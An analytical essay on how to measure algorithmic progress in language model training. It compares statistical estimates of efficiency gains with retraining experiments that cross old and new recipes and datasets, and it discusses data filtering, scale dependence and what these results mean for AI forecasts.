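For transformers that follow the Kaplan rule, the factor by which compute is wasted rises from about 2.5 to 3.7 as compute grows about fourfold to 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP. Dividing compute better would therefore seem, by itself, to improve efficiency by about 50% in a year. Around 10^19 FLOP, the same comparison shows almost no progress.

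The figure of zero progress also assumes that the gain from mixture-of-experts designs does not grow with compute. If it does grow, as the later studies suggest, the series also improves against dense Transformers. The series would still show no progress against an earlier model of its own design, since only the amount of compute changes.

A single annual rate is therefore incomplete without its reference algorithm and the range of compute it covers. The rate also depends on the target. Ho and colleagues found halving times for different fixed targets that are equivalent to rates from 1.7-fold to 4.1-fold a year.

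Which reference model to use depends on the question. An LSTM is a reasonable reference for measuring how far language modelling has come since 2012. But an estimate of how much compute next year's inventions will save a developer who already uses a modern Transformer needs that Transformer as the reference, because a rate measured against LSTMs could greatly overstate the saving.

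## Crossing model recipes and datasets from 2019 to 2025

Recipes and datasets have improved together, so we cannot tell from a historical trend how much each contributed. Training old recipes on new data and new recipes on old data can separate their effects. The precedent is a test of SAT solvers, the logic programs described earlier. In *A Time Leap Challenge for SAT-Solving*, Fichte, Hecher and Szeider (2020) gave 200 problems to three solvers from 1996 to 2003 and three from 2016 to 2019. Each solver had 15 minutes per problem on a computer from 1999 and again on one from 2019. The table gives the average share of problems solved.

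| | 1999 computer | 2019 computer |
|---|---|---|
| Old solvers | 26.3% | 40.0% |
| New solvers | 46.8% | 95.5% |

A historical trend includes only the first and last of these four results, a rise of 69.2 percentage points. The other two show that a new computer alone adds 13.7 points and new solvers alone add 20.5. These gains sum to 34.2 points, so about half of the total improvement appears only when new solvers run on a new computer. The gain attributed to hardware therefore depends on the order of the upgrades. It is 13.7 points if the computer is upgraded first and 48.7 if the solvers are.

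In an extreme case, the winner of the 2019 solver competition solved 195 problems on the new computer but only 77 on the old one, where both of the other new solvers solved more. Fichte and colleagues suspect that tuning for modern hardware is part of the reason.

### Seven recipes and seven datasets

In *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025), AI researcher Beren Millidge proposed a similar experiment for language models, which would train models with recipes from 2022 and 2025 on data from each year, using the same compute. Millidge expected the data to matter most. Millidge observed that Alibaba's Qwen3 has nearly the same architecture and training setup as Meta's older Llama 2 but performs far better, and attributed most of the difference to training text that is closer to the tasks used to test models. But Qwen3's dataset is also larger, so this comparison cannot separate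 the effect of the text's quality from the effect of its amount.

Patel and Han ran a larger version of this experiment in September 2026. For each year from 2019 to 2025, they chose one published recipe and one public dataset. The recipes range from GPT-2 to OLMo-2, an open model from the research institute Ai2. Over that period, developers adopted rotary encoding, RMSNorm, SwiGLU and QK-norm, along with better optimisers, learning-rate schedules and initial parameters.

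The datasets range from OpenWebText to UltraFineWeb. OpenWebText holds about 9 billion tokens from web pages that Reddit users had linked to and upvoted. UltraFineWeb's developers filtered a much larger collection of web pages with a classifier trained to predict which text would improve a model's performance.

Patel and Han trained networks from scratch at five compute budgets from 10^17 to 10^19 FLOP. For each combination of model recipe and dataset, they looked for the network size that gave the lowest loss at each budget on held-out text from the same dataset. Every run used GPT-2's tokeniser, sequences of 2,048 tokens and the same batch size. They mainly tuned the peak learning rate. They tried several values at five pairings of network size and amount of text, then fitted a formula to set the rate for other pairings. For OLMo-2, they set the rate using its developers' published rule.

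Patel and Han compared datasets by the average score on ten fairly easy tasks, mostly multiple-choice questions. They could not use loss on one fixed text, because a network does best on text that resembles its training data. Loss can also rank datasets differently from tests of ability. In *Diffusion Language Models are Super Data Learners* (2025), networks trained on medium-quality text had the lowest validation loss, even though benchmark scores improved with higher-quality text.

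The gain at old performance is 10^19 FLOP divided by the smallest budget at which the newer option matched the score that the older one reached with 10^19 FLOP. A 12-fold gain means that the newer option needed about 8 × 10^17 FLOP.

| Change from 2019 to 2025 | Total gain | Gain per year (one standard deviation either side) |
|---|---|---|
| Dataset only | 12.0-fold | 1.51-fold (1.45 to 1.57) |
| Recipe only | 3.7-fold | 1.24-fold (1.19 to 1.29) |
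| Both | about 15-fold | 1.57-fold (1.49 to 1.65) |

The 15-fold figure comes from compounding the joint annual rate over six years. That rate is about half the threefold annual gain Ho and colleagues estimated. The gain from data is four times what Gundlach and colleagues allowed for better datasets.

Patel and Han report that data contributed 3.24 times as much to the efficiency gain as recipes did. This is the ratio of the data multiplier (12.0) to the recipe multiplier (3.7). Because gains multiply, comparing their logarithms is more meaningful, and on that scale data contributed 1.9 times as much.

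### Are the two gains independent?

Patel and Han conclude that the gains from recipes and data are mostly independent. They base this on the scores of all 49 combinations at 3.16 × 10^18 FLOP, to which they fitted

score = average + recipe effect + dataset effect

The formula explained 88% of the variation in scores, leaving 12% for noise and for interactions between particular recipes and datasets. But if the recipe and dataset gains in compute were independent, they should multiply to about 44-fold, and the measured joint gain is only about 15-fold. If the errors in the recipe, dataset and joint gains are independent, the shortfall is a little over two standard deviations, so chance alone probably does not explain it. The combined gain from separate Transformer components was also smaller than the product of their individual gains.

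An R² of 0.88 is weak evidence that recipes and datasets have independent effects. Fitting the same kind of formula to the four SAT results explains 89% of their variation, even though half of the improvement required both upgrades. Four results are much easier to fit than 49, but in both cases R² measures how well separate effects describe the whole table, so a good overall fit can still be wrong about the combination of the newest recipe and the newest data. A dataset that gives poor results with every recipe also raises R², because it adds variation that the dataset effects explain easily. The Pile, a 2020 dataset that did much worse than OpenWebText, may have had this effect.

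Even a perfect additive fit would not guarantee that the gains multiply. The invented scores below reproduce the published gains:

| Combination | Score at 10^19 FLOP | Points added by ten times the compute | Gain over the 2019 pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old recipe, old data | 40 | 2.1 | 1 |
| New recipe, old data | 42 | 3.5 | 3.7-fold |
| Old recipe, new data | 44 | 3.7 | 12-fold |
| New recipe, new data | 46 | 5.1 | 15-fold |

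At 10^19 FLOP, the new recipe adds 2 points, the new data add 4 and the two together add 6. The slopes also add, so the scores are exactly additive at every budget. The compute gain, in factors of ten, equals the lead in points divided by the slope of the newer combination's curve. Both changes together give 6/5.1, or 1.18, factors of ten, which is a 15-fold gain. Separately, the recipe gives 2/3.5 factors of ten, or 3.7-fold, and the data give 4/3.7, or 12-fold. The product of the separate gains overstates the joint gain because each separate curve is flatter than the joint one.

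The gains multiply when measured in the other direction. To match the three newer combinations' scores at 10^19 FLOP, the old pair would need about 9, 80 and 720 times as much compute, and 9 × 80 is 720. This happens because all three figures use the old pair's slope, so adding score improvements multiplies the compute gains. In this example, the joint gain at new performance, which is the kind forecasters need, is almost 50 times the 15-fold figure.

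Patel and Han's real curves may not look like this. The new recipe and the new data may instead correct some of the same weaknesses, in which case the newest pair's score itself would improve by less than the sum of the two separate gains. One run per combination is too few to distinguish these explanations, but repeating the four corner combinations several times at each budget would do so. If the slopes differ as in the example, the joint gain should grow with compute.

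The share of the gain due to data also depends on whether the data or the recipe is changed first. Starting from the 2019 recipe and dataset, switching to the new data first gives a 12-fold gain, and the new recipe then adds a further factor of only about 1.25. Switching to the new recipe first gives a 3.7-fold gain, and the new data then add a further factor of 4. On a logarithmic scale, data account for 92% of the joint gain in the first case and 52% in the second.

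### Better data help more with a better recipe

*DataComp-LM* (2024) provides a similar test at a larger scale. It is a benchmark in which researchers keep the training recipe fixed and compete to find better training text. One experiment crossed two training settings with two datasets, one of which had been filtered with a quality classifier. Each network had 7 billion parameters and trained on about 140 billion tokens, which took about 6 × 10^21 FLOP.

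| Training settings | Core tasks, without the filter | Core tasks, with the filter | MMLU, without the filter | MMLU, with the filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lower learning rate, stronger weight decay | 38.3 | 41.0 | 25.4 | 29.2 |
| Higher learning rate, weaker weight decay | 39.7 | 44.1 | 25.5 | 38.3 |

*DataComp-LM* describes the two improvements as seemingly orthogonal, meaning that each helps regardless of the other. Their gains do add up, but the filter helps more with the better settings. It raises the core score by 2.7 points in the first row and 4.4 in the second, and the MMLU score by 3.8 and 12.8 points. MMLU questions have four options, so a score of 25 is no better than guessing, and without the filter the better settings made almost no difference to the MMLU score.

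The ranking of datasets is more stable across recipes than the gaps between their scores. In smaller networks, the benchmark's own filtered dataset, DCLM-Baseline, beat two older ones, RedPajama and C4, under all five combinations of learning rate and weight decay. Its lead over C4 ranged from 4.2 to 6.5 points. Dataset scores also correlated strongly between a modified Transformer and Mamba, a recurrent design. A developer can therefore usually expect a better dataset to remain better with another recipe, though the size of the gain may change.

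Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs on the Line*, offer a possible reason for this. They compared each network's loss on general text with its loss on test questions, using over 6,000 saved checkpoints. Changing the training data substantially shifted the relation between the two losses, but switching from a Transformer to Mamba or changing the optimiser settings had little effect on it. A better recipe therefore seems to help on test questions mainly by lowering loss on general text, while the data determine how much that reduction lowers loss on the questions.

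Some changes to the training method affect how much a model gains from better data. *Diffusion Language Models are Super Data Learners* compared ordinary language models with diffusion models, which generate text by filling in missing tokens over several steps. Both improved with better text, but the ordinary models seemed more sensitive to its quality.

### Limits of the experiment

The 3.7-fold gain for recipes leaves out several kinds of progress. GPT-2 was already a Transformer, so the gain excludes the switch from the LSTM. Patel and Han also held the tokeniser and sequence length fixed, and did not count methods that make a trained model cheaper to run. They argue that work on recipes was valuable mainly because it made larger training runs possible, by preventing them from breaking down or running out of memory. An experiment at 10^19 FLOP can hardly measure this benefit.

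According to *Physics of Language Models* (2026), careful tuning can almost eliminate the differences between architectures when networks have 1.3 billion parameters and train on 100 billion tokens. Training one such network takes about 80 times as much compute as Patel and Han's largest runs.

Better recipes can still produce large gains at small scale. Contestants in the NanoGPT speedrun achieved a roughly 30-fold gain without changing the training text. But they optimised for a single target, whereas Patel and Han used recipes that developers had published for general use. Patel and Han's 3.7-fold gain is therefore a fair estimate of what those recipes add at this scale, but not of the largest gain possible.

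Patel and Han expect the true uncertainty in the recipe gains to be larger than their error bars, because they searched so few tuning settings. For example, the recipe from GPT-NeoX, an open model from 2022, did better than GPT-2's recipe up to 3.16 × 10^18 FLOP but worse at 10^19, although its loss on educational web text was lower. Noise in the test scores may explain the reversal. Training with their version of GPT-3's recipe was also unstable on the Pile. Choosing a different recipe or dataset to represent each year could change the yearly figures considerably.

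The Pile probably scored poorly because of the tasks chosen for the test. The Pile combines 22 sources, including scientific papers, computer code, patents and parliamentary proceedings, whereas the ten tasks mostly resemble ordinary English web text. A programming test could have reversed the ranking. Patel and Han also expect the Pile to overtake OpenWebText in larger runs because the Pile contains much more text.

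The training budgets are too small for dataset size to matter much. At 20 tokens per parameter, a model trained with 10^19 FLOP would have about 290 million parameters and see 5.8 billion tokens, so even OpenWebText's 9 billion tokens are enough to avoid repeating data. GPT-3 trained on 300 billion tokens, which would take about 33 passes through OpenWebText. The 12-fold gain therefore comes almost entirely from the quality of the text and how well it suits the tasks. At larger budgets, newer datasets would have the further advantage of needing fewer repeated passes.

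### Matching the data to the test

Part of any gain from filtering comes from choosing text that resembles the benchmark. *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025) measured this effect by keeping the web documents most similar to practice examples from ten benchmarks. Across budgets from 10^19 to 10^22 FLOP, this gave an average 4.7-fold gain on those benchmarks over using the whole pool, which had already been partly cleaned.

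The gain varied widely between tasks. It was 10.4-fold on ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions, and 1.8-fold on WinoGrande, which tests whether a model can work out what an ambiguous word refers to. Choosing text to match one set of tests also made the network worse at others. On 39 other benchmarks, it scored 44.2, compared with 46.3 for a network trained on text selected by the general-purpose DCLM-Baseline filter.

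This supports Millidge's argument that developers have improved scores by choosing data for the tasks they measure. It also makes "data progress" harder to interpret, because a 12-fold gain on ten multiple-choice tasks may correspond to a much smaller gain in general ability. But Millidge had in mind synthetic mathematics and code, expert-written answers, and practice environments for AI agents, as well as web text. Patel and Han mostly tested different selections of web pages, so they may have missed much of the progress Millidge described.

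### Filtering at larger scale

The best amount of filtering depends on compute, as *Scaling Laws for Data Filtering* (2024) had already argued. In the benchmark-matching experiments, keeping only the best 3% of the text worked best below about 10^21 FLOP. The best option was 10% around 10^22 FLOP and 30% beyond 10^23. This last result is an extrapolation, since the runs used to fit it stopped at 6 × 10^21 FLOP. The fitted rule is

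percentage kept = 4 × 10^−5 × C^0.25

where C is training compute. Taken literally, it recommends keeping everything at about 4 × 10^25 FLOP, but *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* warns that another formula might fit better as the percentage approaches 100.

*DataDecide* (2025) compared 25 datasets on ten tasks and favoured choosing data by testing at a single small model size. This works when the ranking of datasets stays the same as compute grows. It can fail when the datasets differ in how strictly they were filtered, because the best filter can change with compute.

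Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto (2026), in *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, tested whether filtering is necessary. They took random samples of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, and compared the raw text with the output of five filters that kept between 2% and 50% of it. They trained networks with 15 million to 7 billion parameters for many passes over the same text.

With a sample of 670 million tokens, raw text gave the worst loss at small compute budgets and the best at large ones, but only when the network had at least 330 million parameters and trained for long enough. A network with 15 million parameters showed no sign of doing better on raw text than on four of the filtered versions, even with more training. Larger networks could even learn from documents whose words the experimenters had randomly shuffled. Mohri and colleagues suggest that a large network has enough capacity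 to learn from bad text without disturbing what it learns from good text.

The compute needed for raw text to outperform filtered text grows quickly with the size of the sample. A network with a billion parameters needed about one pass through a sample of 670 million tokens, three passes through 2 billion and ten through 10 billion. Mohri and colleagues extrapolated this pattern to the 240 trillion tokens of Common Crawl and estimated that raw text would overtake RefinedWeb, a widely used filtered version, at about 10^30 FLOP. That is about 2,000 times their estimate for the largest current training runs. At 600 tokens per parameter, which they assume in one version of the calculation, this much compute would train a network of about 17 trillion parameters.

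The extrapolation covers a 24,000-fold increase in the amount of text, so the 10^30 figure is very uncertain. It is also compatible with Patel and Han's results, because the two experiments had opposite constraints. Patel and Han's networks had plenty of text and little compute, which favours strict filters. Mohri and colleagues limited the text and kept adding compute until discarding text became wasteful. They still expect filtering to matter when compute is the bottleneck.

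Large developers are between these situations. The DCLM-Baseline filter keeps about 1% of Common Crawl, or 3.8 trillion tokens, while a network with a trillion parameters needs about 20 trillion under the rule of 20 tokens per parameter. Patel and Han note that leading developers train on up to 100 times more text than that rule recommends, so a very strict filter would force many repeated passes over the same text. They accept that data quality may therefore matter less in larger networks. At current budgets, moderate filtering probably still saves compute, but a filter as strict as the best one at 10^19 FLOP is likely to save much less or even increase the compute needed.

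## Comparing the models' predictions with the retraining results

Retraining experiments measure the total gain between two dates, so a progress model's annual rate has to be compounded over the same period before the two can be compared. The model's score is this predicted gain divided by the measured gain. Ho and colleagues published their statistical model in 2024, before the retraining results used here, so those results could not have influenced its central estimate of one halving every eight months. Nobody registered these predictions in advance, but they follow from the published rates.

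| Prediction and measurement | Years | Training compute (FLOP) | Performance measure | Predicted gain | Measured gain | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Statistical model; grid of recipes and datasets | 2019–2025 | 10^19 | Ten question-answering tasks | 510-fold | 15-fold | 34 times too high |
| Statistical model; GPT-2 and nanochat | 2019–2026 | 10^21 (old), 4 × 10^19 (new) | 22 tests | 1,400-fold | 22- to 44-fold | 33 to 66 times too high |
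| Statistical model; reconstruction from LSTM runs | 2014–2023 | 1.3 × 10^22, extrapolated | Loss on web text | 12,000- to 22,000-fold | 3,360-fold | 3 to 7 times too high |
| Statistical model; reconstruction from LSTM runs | 2012–2023 | 1.3 × 10^22, extrapolated | Loss on web text | 93,000- to 200,000-fold | 3,360-fold | 28 to 59 times too high |
| Statistical model of the Transformer alone; LSTM and Transformer runs | 2017 | 2 × 10^18, extrapolated | Loss on web text | 7- to 10-fold | 77-fold | 8 to 11 times too low |
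| Ablations; speedrun records | 2019–2023 | About 10^18 | Loss on web text | 2.85-fold | 6.77-fold | 2.4 times too low |

### Progress from 2019 to 2025

The statistical model predicts a halving every eight months, which is a 2.83-fold gain a year, or about 510-fold over six years. In the grid that Patel and Han trained for the Dwarkesh Podcast, changing both recipe and dataset gave a 1.57-fold gain a year, or about 15-fold over the same period. On a logarithmic scale, that is 43% of the predicted progress.

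The measured 15-fold gain falls below the model's interval in the original version of the paper but inside it in the version published at the NeurIPS conference. The original interval of 5 to 14 months converts to a gain between 35-fold and 22,000-fold over six years. The measurement would still be below that range if it were two standard deviations higher (about 27-fold). In the NeurIPS version, Ho and colleagues widened the interval to about 2 to 22 months, which Epoch AI attributes to updated data. This converts to a gain between 10-fold and 69 billion-fold, a range so wide that it rules out very little. Much of the extra width comes from pooling several formulas. The preferred formula alone now has a median of 6.1 months and an interval of 3.3 to 11.3 months, which implies a gain of at least 83-fold. That is further above the measurement than the original lower bound of 35-fold.

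These intervals describe the average rate of progress, whereas the grid's joint gain compares one recipe and dataset from 2019 with one of each from 2025. The statistical model's typical error for a single language model is equal to about two years of progress. If the errors for the 2019 and 2025 models are independent, the typical error for the difference between them is about 2.8 years. A 34-fold miss is equal to 3.4 years, so it is not very surprising. However, the 2.8-year figure is probably too large for this comparison, because published results also differ in tokenisation and test procedure, which Patel and Han held fixed.

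Scale probably explains much of the gap. In Gundlach and colleagues' extrapolation, growing budgets alone raise the Transformer's advantage over the LSTM 17-fold between 2017 and 2023, and the statistical model can misattribute this rise to new inventions. The grid's measurements exclude the rise because its oldest recipe already uses a Transformer. Dividing the 510-fold prediction by 17 gives 30-fold, twice the measurement, although the 17 rests on a long extrapolation.

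The grid's own gain is less likely to reach 510-fold in larger runs. To do so at 10^22 FLOP, it would have to grow 3.2-fold for every tenfold increase in compute. Even the gain from LSTM to Transformer grows only 1.9-fold over the same increase, and the gain from filtering data may shrink.

The grid also leaves out some innovations. Patel and Han searched for the best network size for every combination, so the grid does not measure the gain from dividing compute better, and their 2025 recipe does not use a mixture-of-experts model. Including these might double the measured gain to 30-fold at 10^19 FLOP. At 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, dividing compute better gives a gain of up to 3.7-fold, and mixture-of-experts designs give 2- to 7-fold. The total would be 110- to 390-fold, but only if all the gains multiply in full and the data gain does not shrink.

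The difference in performance measures probably makes the statistical model look better than it is. It describes how well networks predict Wikipedia and Penn Treebank text, while the grid uses tasks on which filtered data are especially helpful. If the grid had used loss instead, its gain might have been smaller. However, an Epoch AI comparison supports faster progress. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b does much better than GPT-3 on MMLU with the same training compute, which implies a 2- to 5-fold gain a year, but that figure includes post-training.

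Selection bias alone could explain the gap. Suppose that training sets doubled in size every year and that labs with better algorithms tended to use less data. In Whitfill's simplified setting, a true rate of 1.57-fold a year would look like 2.83-fold if r, his measure of this relation, were about −0.34. Nobody has measured r, so this shows only that a moderate bias would be enough. Whitfill's first-pass correction is far too strong for these data. It divides the annual logarithmic rate by nine, which cuts the six-year prediction to twofold.

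Tuning is a weaker explanation. The grid used a modern search to choose the 2019 recipe's learning rate and network size, which should reduce the measured gain. But OpenAI's original GPT-2 run had no such search, and comparing it with nanochat still gives a gain of only 1.6- to 1.7-fold a year.

Some of the gap may come from the formula rather than the data. Ho and colleagues also looked directly in their dataset for later models that matched an earlier model's perplexity with less compute. The compute needed to match Megatron-LM, a large Transformer from 2019, halved every 11.7 months, and the compute needed to match ALiBi, a later Transformer, halved every 16.6 months. Over six years, these rates amount to 71-fold and 20-fold reductions. Both are much closer to the grid than 510-fold is, though each comes from a line fitted to only a few models.

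The newer, faster estimates have no comparable test. Over two years, Ho and colleagues' rate from benchmark scores implies a 36-fold gain and the median in *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* implies a 256-fold gain, compared with 2.5-fold at the grid's rate. However, the faster estimates can include gains from post-training and from learning from larger models, which the grid does not include.

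### Aligning the dates of the 22,000-fold gain

The 22,000-fold gain covers 2014 to 2023. Ho and colleagues start in 2014 because the earliest model in their data with known training compute appeared that year. Their pooled median halving time of 7.5 months reproduces the total without counting an extra year, since nine years contain 14.4 halvings and 2^14.4 is about 22,000. The match may be partly luck, because the paper's first version gave the same total with a pooled median of 7.8 months, which yields only 15,000.

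Gundlach and colleagues date the figure to 2012–2023 in their ICML abstract, and in the paper they compare it with their 3,360-fold reconstruction for the same eleven years. The annual rate they give for the reconstruction, 2.1-fold, matches that total when compounded over eleven years. But the figure for the statistical model doesn't match its annual rate of 2.83-fold, which compounds to about 93,000-fold over the same period. A halving time of 7.5 months would give about 200,000-fold.

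A comparison over 2014–2023 is also valid, because the reconstruction contains no gain before the Transformer appeared in 2017, so its total is the same whether it starts in 2012 or 2014. The statistical model assumes an 8- or 9-fold gain between 2012 and 2014, which is why its error is so much larger over the longer period.

The shorter comparison is fairer to the statistical model. The reconstruction trains its LSTM with mostly modern methods, so any improvement in training methods between 2012 and 2017 strengthens the baseline instead of counting as progress. The true gain since 2012 could therefore be well above 3,360-fold.

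Adding the published allowances for better datasets and tokenisers raises the reconstructed gain to about 16,000-fold. That is within the range predicted for 2014–2023, but a factor of 6 to 12 below the range for 2012–2023. A better-tuned LSTM would instead reduce the reconstructed gain. Selection bias could have inflated the statistical estimate, but it cannot affect the LSTM runs, because the experimenters set the compute.

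The reconstruction is too uncertain to reject the statistical model over either period. The reconstruction's narrower sensitivity range is 485-fold to 35,860-fold, and its wider one is 17-fold to 2.16 million-fold. The statistical model's original interval over eleven years is also wide, from 690-fold to 89 million-fold, and includes 3,360-fold.

### The gain from the Transformer

The statistical model does worse at isolating the effect of one invention. Ho and colleagues first estimated that the Transformer was equivalent to a 7.2-fold increase in compute, then raised the estimate to 9.6 in the published version, with a 90% interval from 4.3 to 34.5. Even the top of that interval is less than half the 77-fold gain that Gundlach and colleagues extrapolated for 2017.

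Gundlach and colleagues attribute the figure of a 60-fold gain to Ho and colleagues, but the statistical model did not produce it. Ho and colleagues mention a 61-fold gain only as an example, citing Hernandez and Brown's translation comparison.

The two methods agree at very small scale, where the experiments found a 7.9-fold gap between the LSTM and the modern Transformer, but they diverge as compute increases. Most of the statistical model's data lies between 4 × 10^17 and 10^22 FLOP. With the LSTM's compute fixed, the fitted lines give a gain from the early Transformer of about 18-fold at the bottom of that range and 220-fold at the top. The published statistical estimate at 10^22 FLOP is 8.4-fold, and the upper end of its interval is 19.5.

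The main cause is that the formula represents the Transformer's advantage as a single constant, so any part of the advantage that grows with compute is counted elsewhere, most likely in the yearly trend. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* similarly argues that the eight-month halving time is largely an artefact of developers gaining more from the Transformer as they scale it up. The statistical model can therefore be roughly right about total progress while greatly understating the Transformer's contribution.

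Other explanations seem less important. The statistical estimate compares Transformers with a mixture of older recurrent networks, LSTMs and state space models (a newer recurrent family), some of which may be stronger than a plain LSTM. Limited tuning may also have understated the LSTM's performance in the experiments. The performance measure is unlikely to explain the gap, because the experiments used short sequences, which suit LSTMs.

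### Ablations and speedruns from 2019 to 2023

Gundlach compared a prediction of 2.85-fold from the earlier experiments with a 6.77-fold gain inferred from the NanoGPT speedrun. The speedrun figure comes from spreading a total gain of about 28-fold evenly over 2019 to 2026, not from measuring the gain between 2019 and 2023 directly. If the 2.85-fold prediction and the 28-fold total are both right, ideas from 2023 to 2026 would have to supply the remaining 10-fold, or about 2.2-fold a year.

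The predicted 2.85-fold gain appears to be the product of 1.33 for the modern Transformer components, 2 for mixture-of-experts designs and 1.07 for dividing compute better at 10^18 FLOP. If speedrun contestants gained nothing from mixture-of-experts designs, the comparable prediction is 1.4-fold and the gap is nearly fivefold.

However, 1.33 may be too low for the components. Using the 2.7 from individual training curves raises the prediction to 5.8-fold with mixture-of-experts designs and 2.9-fold without them. This calculation is still rough, because GPT-2 already placed normalisation before each layer, so part of the 2.7-fold gain predates 2019.

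Gundlach suggests that contestants tuned their methods too closely to the benchmark, that some of their tricks do not scale, and that the ablations missed some innovations. Patel and Han's results support the first explanation. Their general-purpose recipes improved 1.24-fold a year, or 2.4-fold over four years, which is close to the prediction from ablations and far below the speedrun figure. Selection bias is not a plausible cause of the gap, since neither figure comes from a regression on labs' chosen budgets and both use loss on web text.

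### Dividing the gains among architecture, scale and data

No experiment has varied architecture, compute and data together over the whole period, but the published estimates allow a rough breakdown for 2014–2023. Physical compute grew about a million-fold. The early Transformer's fitted gain over the LSTM is about 15-fold at 1.3 × 10^16 FLOP, a millionth of the 2023 budget. It rises to about 1,300-fold at the full 2023 budget of 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, provided developers allocate compute well. The table adds Gundlach and colleagues' allowances for other changes and for better datasets.

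| Source of growth in effective compute | Factor | Share on a logarithmic scale |
|---|---|---|
| More physical compute | 1,000,000 | 60% |
| Switch to the Transformer, at the 2014 budget | 15 | 12% |
| Growth in the Transformer's gain as budgets rose | 87 | 19% |
| Other changes to the Transformer | 2.6 | 4% |
| Better datasets | 3 | 5% |

The factors multiply to about 10 billion, compared with the 22 billion that Ho and colleagues estimated. The 19% share belongs to architecture and scale jointly, because it required both the Transformer and larger budgets. Scale accounts for 60% of the total if the 19% is assigned to architecture, and 79% if it is assigned to scale. Neither choice is more correct, so the evidence supports only a range for scale's share.

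The division looks different after 2019, when developers already had the Transformer. Better data account for 52–92% of the grid's 15-fold gain on a logarithmic scale, depending on whether the data or the recipe changes first. If training compute grew 4.2-fold a year, as Gundlach and colleagues assume, it increased about 5,500-fold over the six years. Compute would then account for about 76% of the growth in effective compute, data for 12–22% and recipes for 2–11%. This calculation assumes that the 15-fold gain holds at much larger scale, which nobody has tested.

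Data's share is also higher because progress is measured on tasks instead of by loss. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* gives a similar rough split of nanochat's 600-fold cost reduction, with 6-fold from hardware, 5-fold from learning algorithms, 2.5-fold from optimising the software and 8-fold from data. Learning algorithms and data together account for a 40-fold reduction, which is within the 22- to 44-fold reduction in operations. The essay offers these factors only as a plausibility check, so the agreement is not independent evidence.

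The statistical model cannot reliably show how much of the algorithmic gain came from data. In the published version, Ho and colleagues find that almost all of the gain came from data efficiency, which in their formula includes better text, and almost none from parameter efficiency. But Epoch AI notes that small changes to the fitting procedure sometimes lead to most of the gain being attributed to parameter efficiency instead.

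### A protocol for a stronger backtest

A stronger test would start by fixing each progress model's constants as of two cut-off dates, the end of 2019 and the end of 2023. The analyst could use Ho and colleagues' published constants unchanged for the 2023 cut-off, but would refit the formula for the 2019 one using only results published by then. The 2019 cut-off is a harder test because the model must predict the period after GPT-2 without any data from it.

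Before training begins, each forecaster should publish a median and an 80% interval for the gain at every compute budget, with separate forecasts for matching the old method's performance and for matching the new method's. Forecasters should also list the innovations the experiment includes, so that a forecast covering mixture-of-experts designs, for example, is not compared with a measurement that excludes them.

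The budgets should cover a wide enough range to distinguish the competing accounts. For progress from 2019 to 2025, the statistical model predicts a gain of about 510-fold at every budget. The grid's gain is 15-fold at every budget if it is constant, but if it grows with compute as fast as the gain from LSTM to Transformer, it reaches 54-fold at 10^21 FLOP and about 100-fold at 10^22.

Such a test is affordable. At nanochat's cost per operation, a run with 10^21 FLOP would cost about $1,700 and one with 10^22 FLOP about $17,000. The old recipe would account for most of the expense, because under these predictions the new recipe should need only between 2 × 10^18 and 7 × 10^19 FLOP to match the old recipe's result at 10^21 FLOP.

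The old dataset, OpenWebText, is too small for a run with 10^21 FLOP unless the text is repeated. At 20 tokens per parameter, such a run uses about 58 billion tokens, or more than six passes through the dataset. The experimenters should keep those repeats in the main comparison, since small datasets were a limit in 2019. A second comparison with equally large samples of old and new text would show how much of the gain comes from data quality alone.

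Researchers should also pick several recipes and datasets for each year at random from a published list of candidates, so that they cannot choose favourable examples. Giving every selected pair the same set of compute budgets follows Whitfill's advice to break the link between compute and algorithm quality. At least three runs per combination would give a usable estimate of chance variation.

Every recipe should receive the same amount of tuning, measured in both compute and trials. Gundlach and colleagues describe a search that uses little compute. At each network size, they try eight learning rates in short runs with 5% of the usual amount of text, fit a curve to find the best rate, and extend the trend to other sizes. The experimenters should check the predicted rate with a few full-length runs, because the best rate for a short run may not suit a long one. The experimenters should also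 report results with each recipe's original settings and with tuning limited to techniques known at the time.

Performance measures should include loss on several texts that no dataset's filter used as a target, and scores on a fixed set of tasks. If the loss and task scores agree, a gain is less likely to have come from choosing data to suit one test.

The scoring rule should use the logarithm of the gain and penalise both wide intervals and misses. The interval score, a standard choice, is the width of the interval plus a penalty if the result falls outside it. For a 95% interval, the penalty is 40 times the distance by which the interval misses the result. Lower scores are better. In powers of ten, the statistical model's original prediction for 2019–2025 has a width of 2.8 and misses by 0.37, so it scores about 17.7. The revised interval of 2 to 22 months, if also treated as a 95% interval,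 contains the result but has a width of 9.9, so it scores 9.9. An interval from 10-fold to 1,000-fold would have scored 2.

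## What the results change in AI forecasts

Many AI forecasts project effective compute by multiplying the compute of today's largest training runs by the expected growth in physical compute and by a constant annual gain from algorithmic progress. Because this gain compounds, a wrong rate can shift a forecast by many years. Ajeya Cotra's "bioanchors" model originally gave a median date of around 2050 for artificial general intelligence. According to Epoch AI, the writer Scott Alexander thinks that date may have been over a decade too late because Cotra underestimated algorithmic progress.

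### Progress with and without more compute

The usual calculation applies the same annual gain at any amount of compute, but part of the gain may depend on scale. In Gundlach and colleagues' fits, the Transformer's gain over the LSTM grows as its compute to the power 0.39. Ho and colleagues estimate a total gain of 2.83-fold a year. If training compute grew 4.2-fold a year over the same period, that growth alone would raise measured efficiency 1.75-fold a year, and new methods and data would supply the remaining 1.62-fold.

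The table projects effective compute five years ahead under both assumptions.

| Growth in training compute | Physical compute | Effective compute, if the gain is the same at every scale | Effective compute, if part of the gain depends on scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.2-fold a year | 1,300-fold | 240,000-fold | 240,000-fold |
| None | 1 | 180-fold | 11-fold |

The two forecasts are identical while compute grows at its old pace, but they differ by a factor of 16 after five years without compute growth. The 1.62-fold rate is close to the 1.57-fold rate that Patel and Han measured by comparing old and new methods at fixed budgets. The match may be a coincidence, since the 0.39 exponent comes from a long extrapolation of small LSTM runs.

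Forethought's 155-fold gain at fixed compute is a poor guide to the next five years, because most of it comes from the one-off switch to the Transformer.

### Are past rates a guide to future ones?

Epoch AI and Gundlach et al. see scale dependence as a reason to expect slower progress if budgets stop growing. Forethought accepts this argument but adds that future progress may then be faster or slower than past rates suggest.

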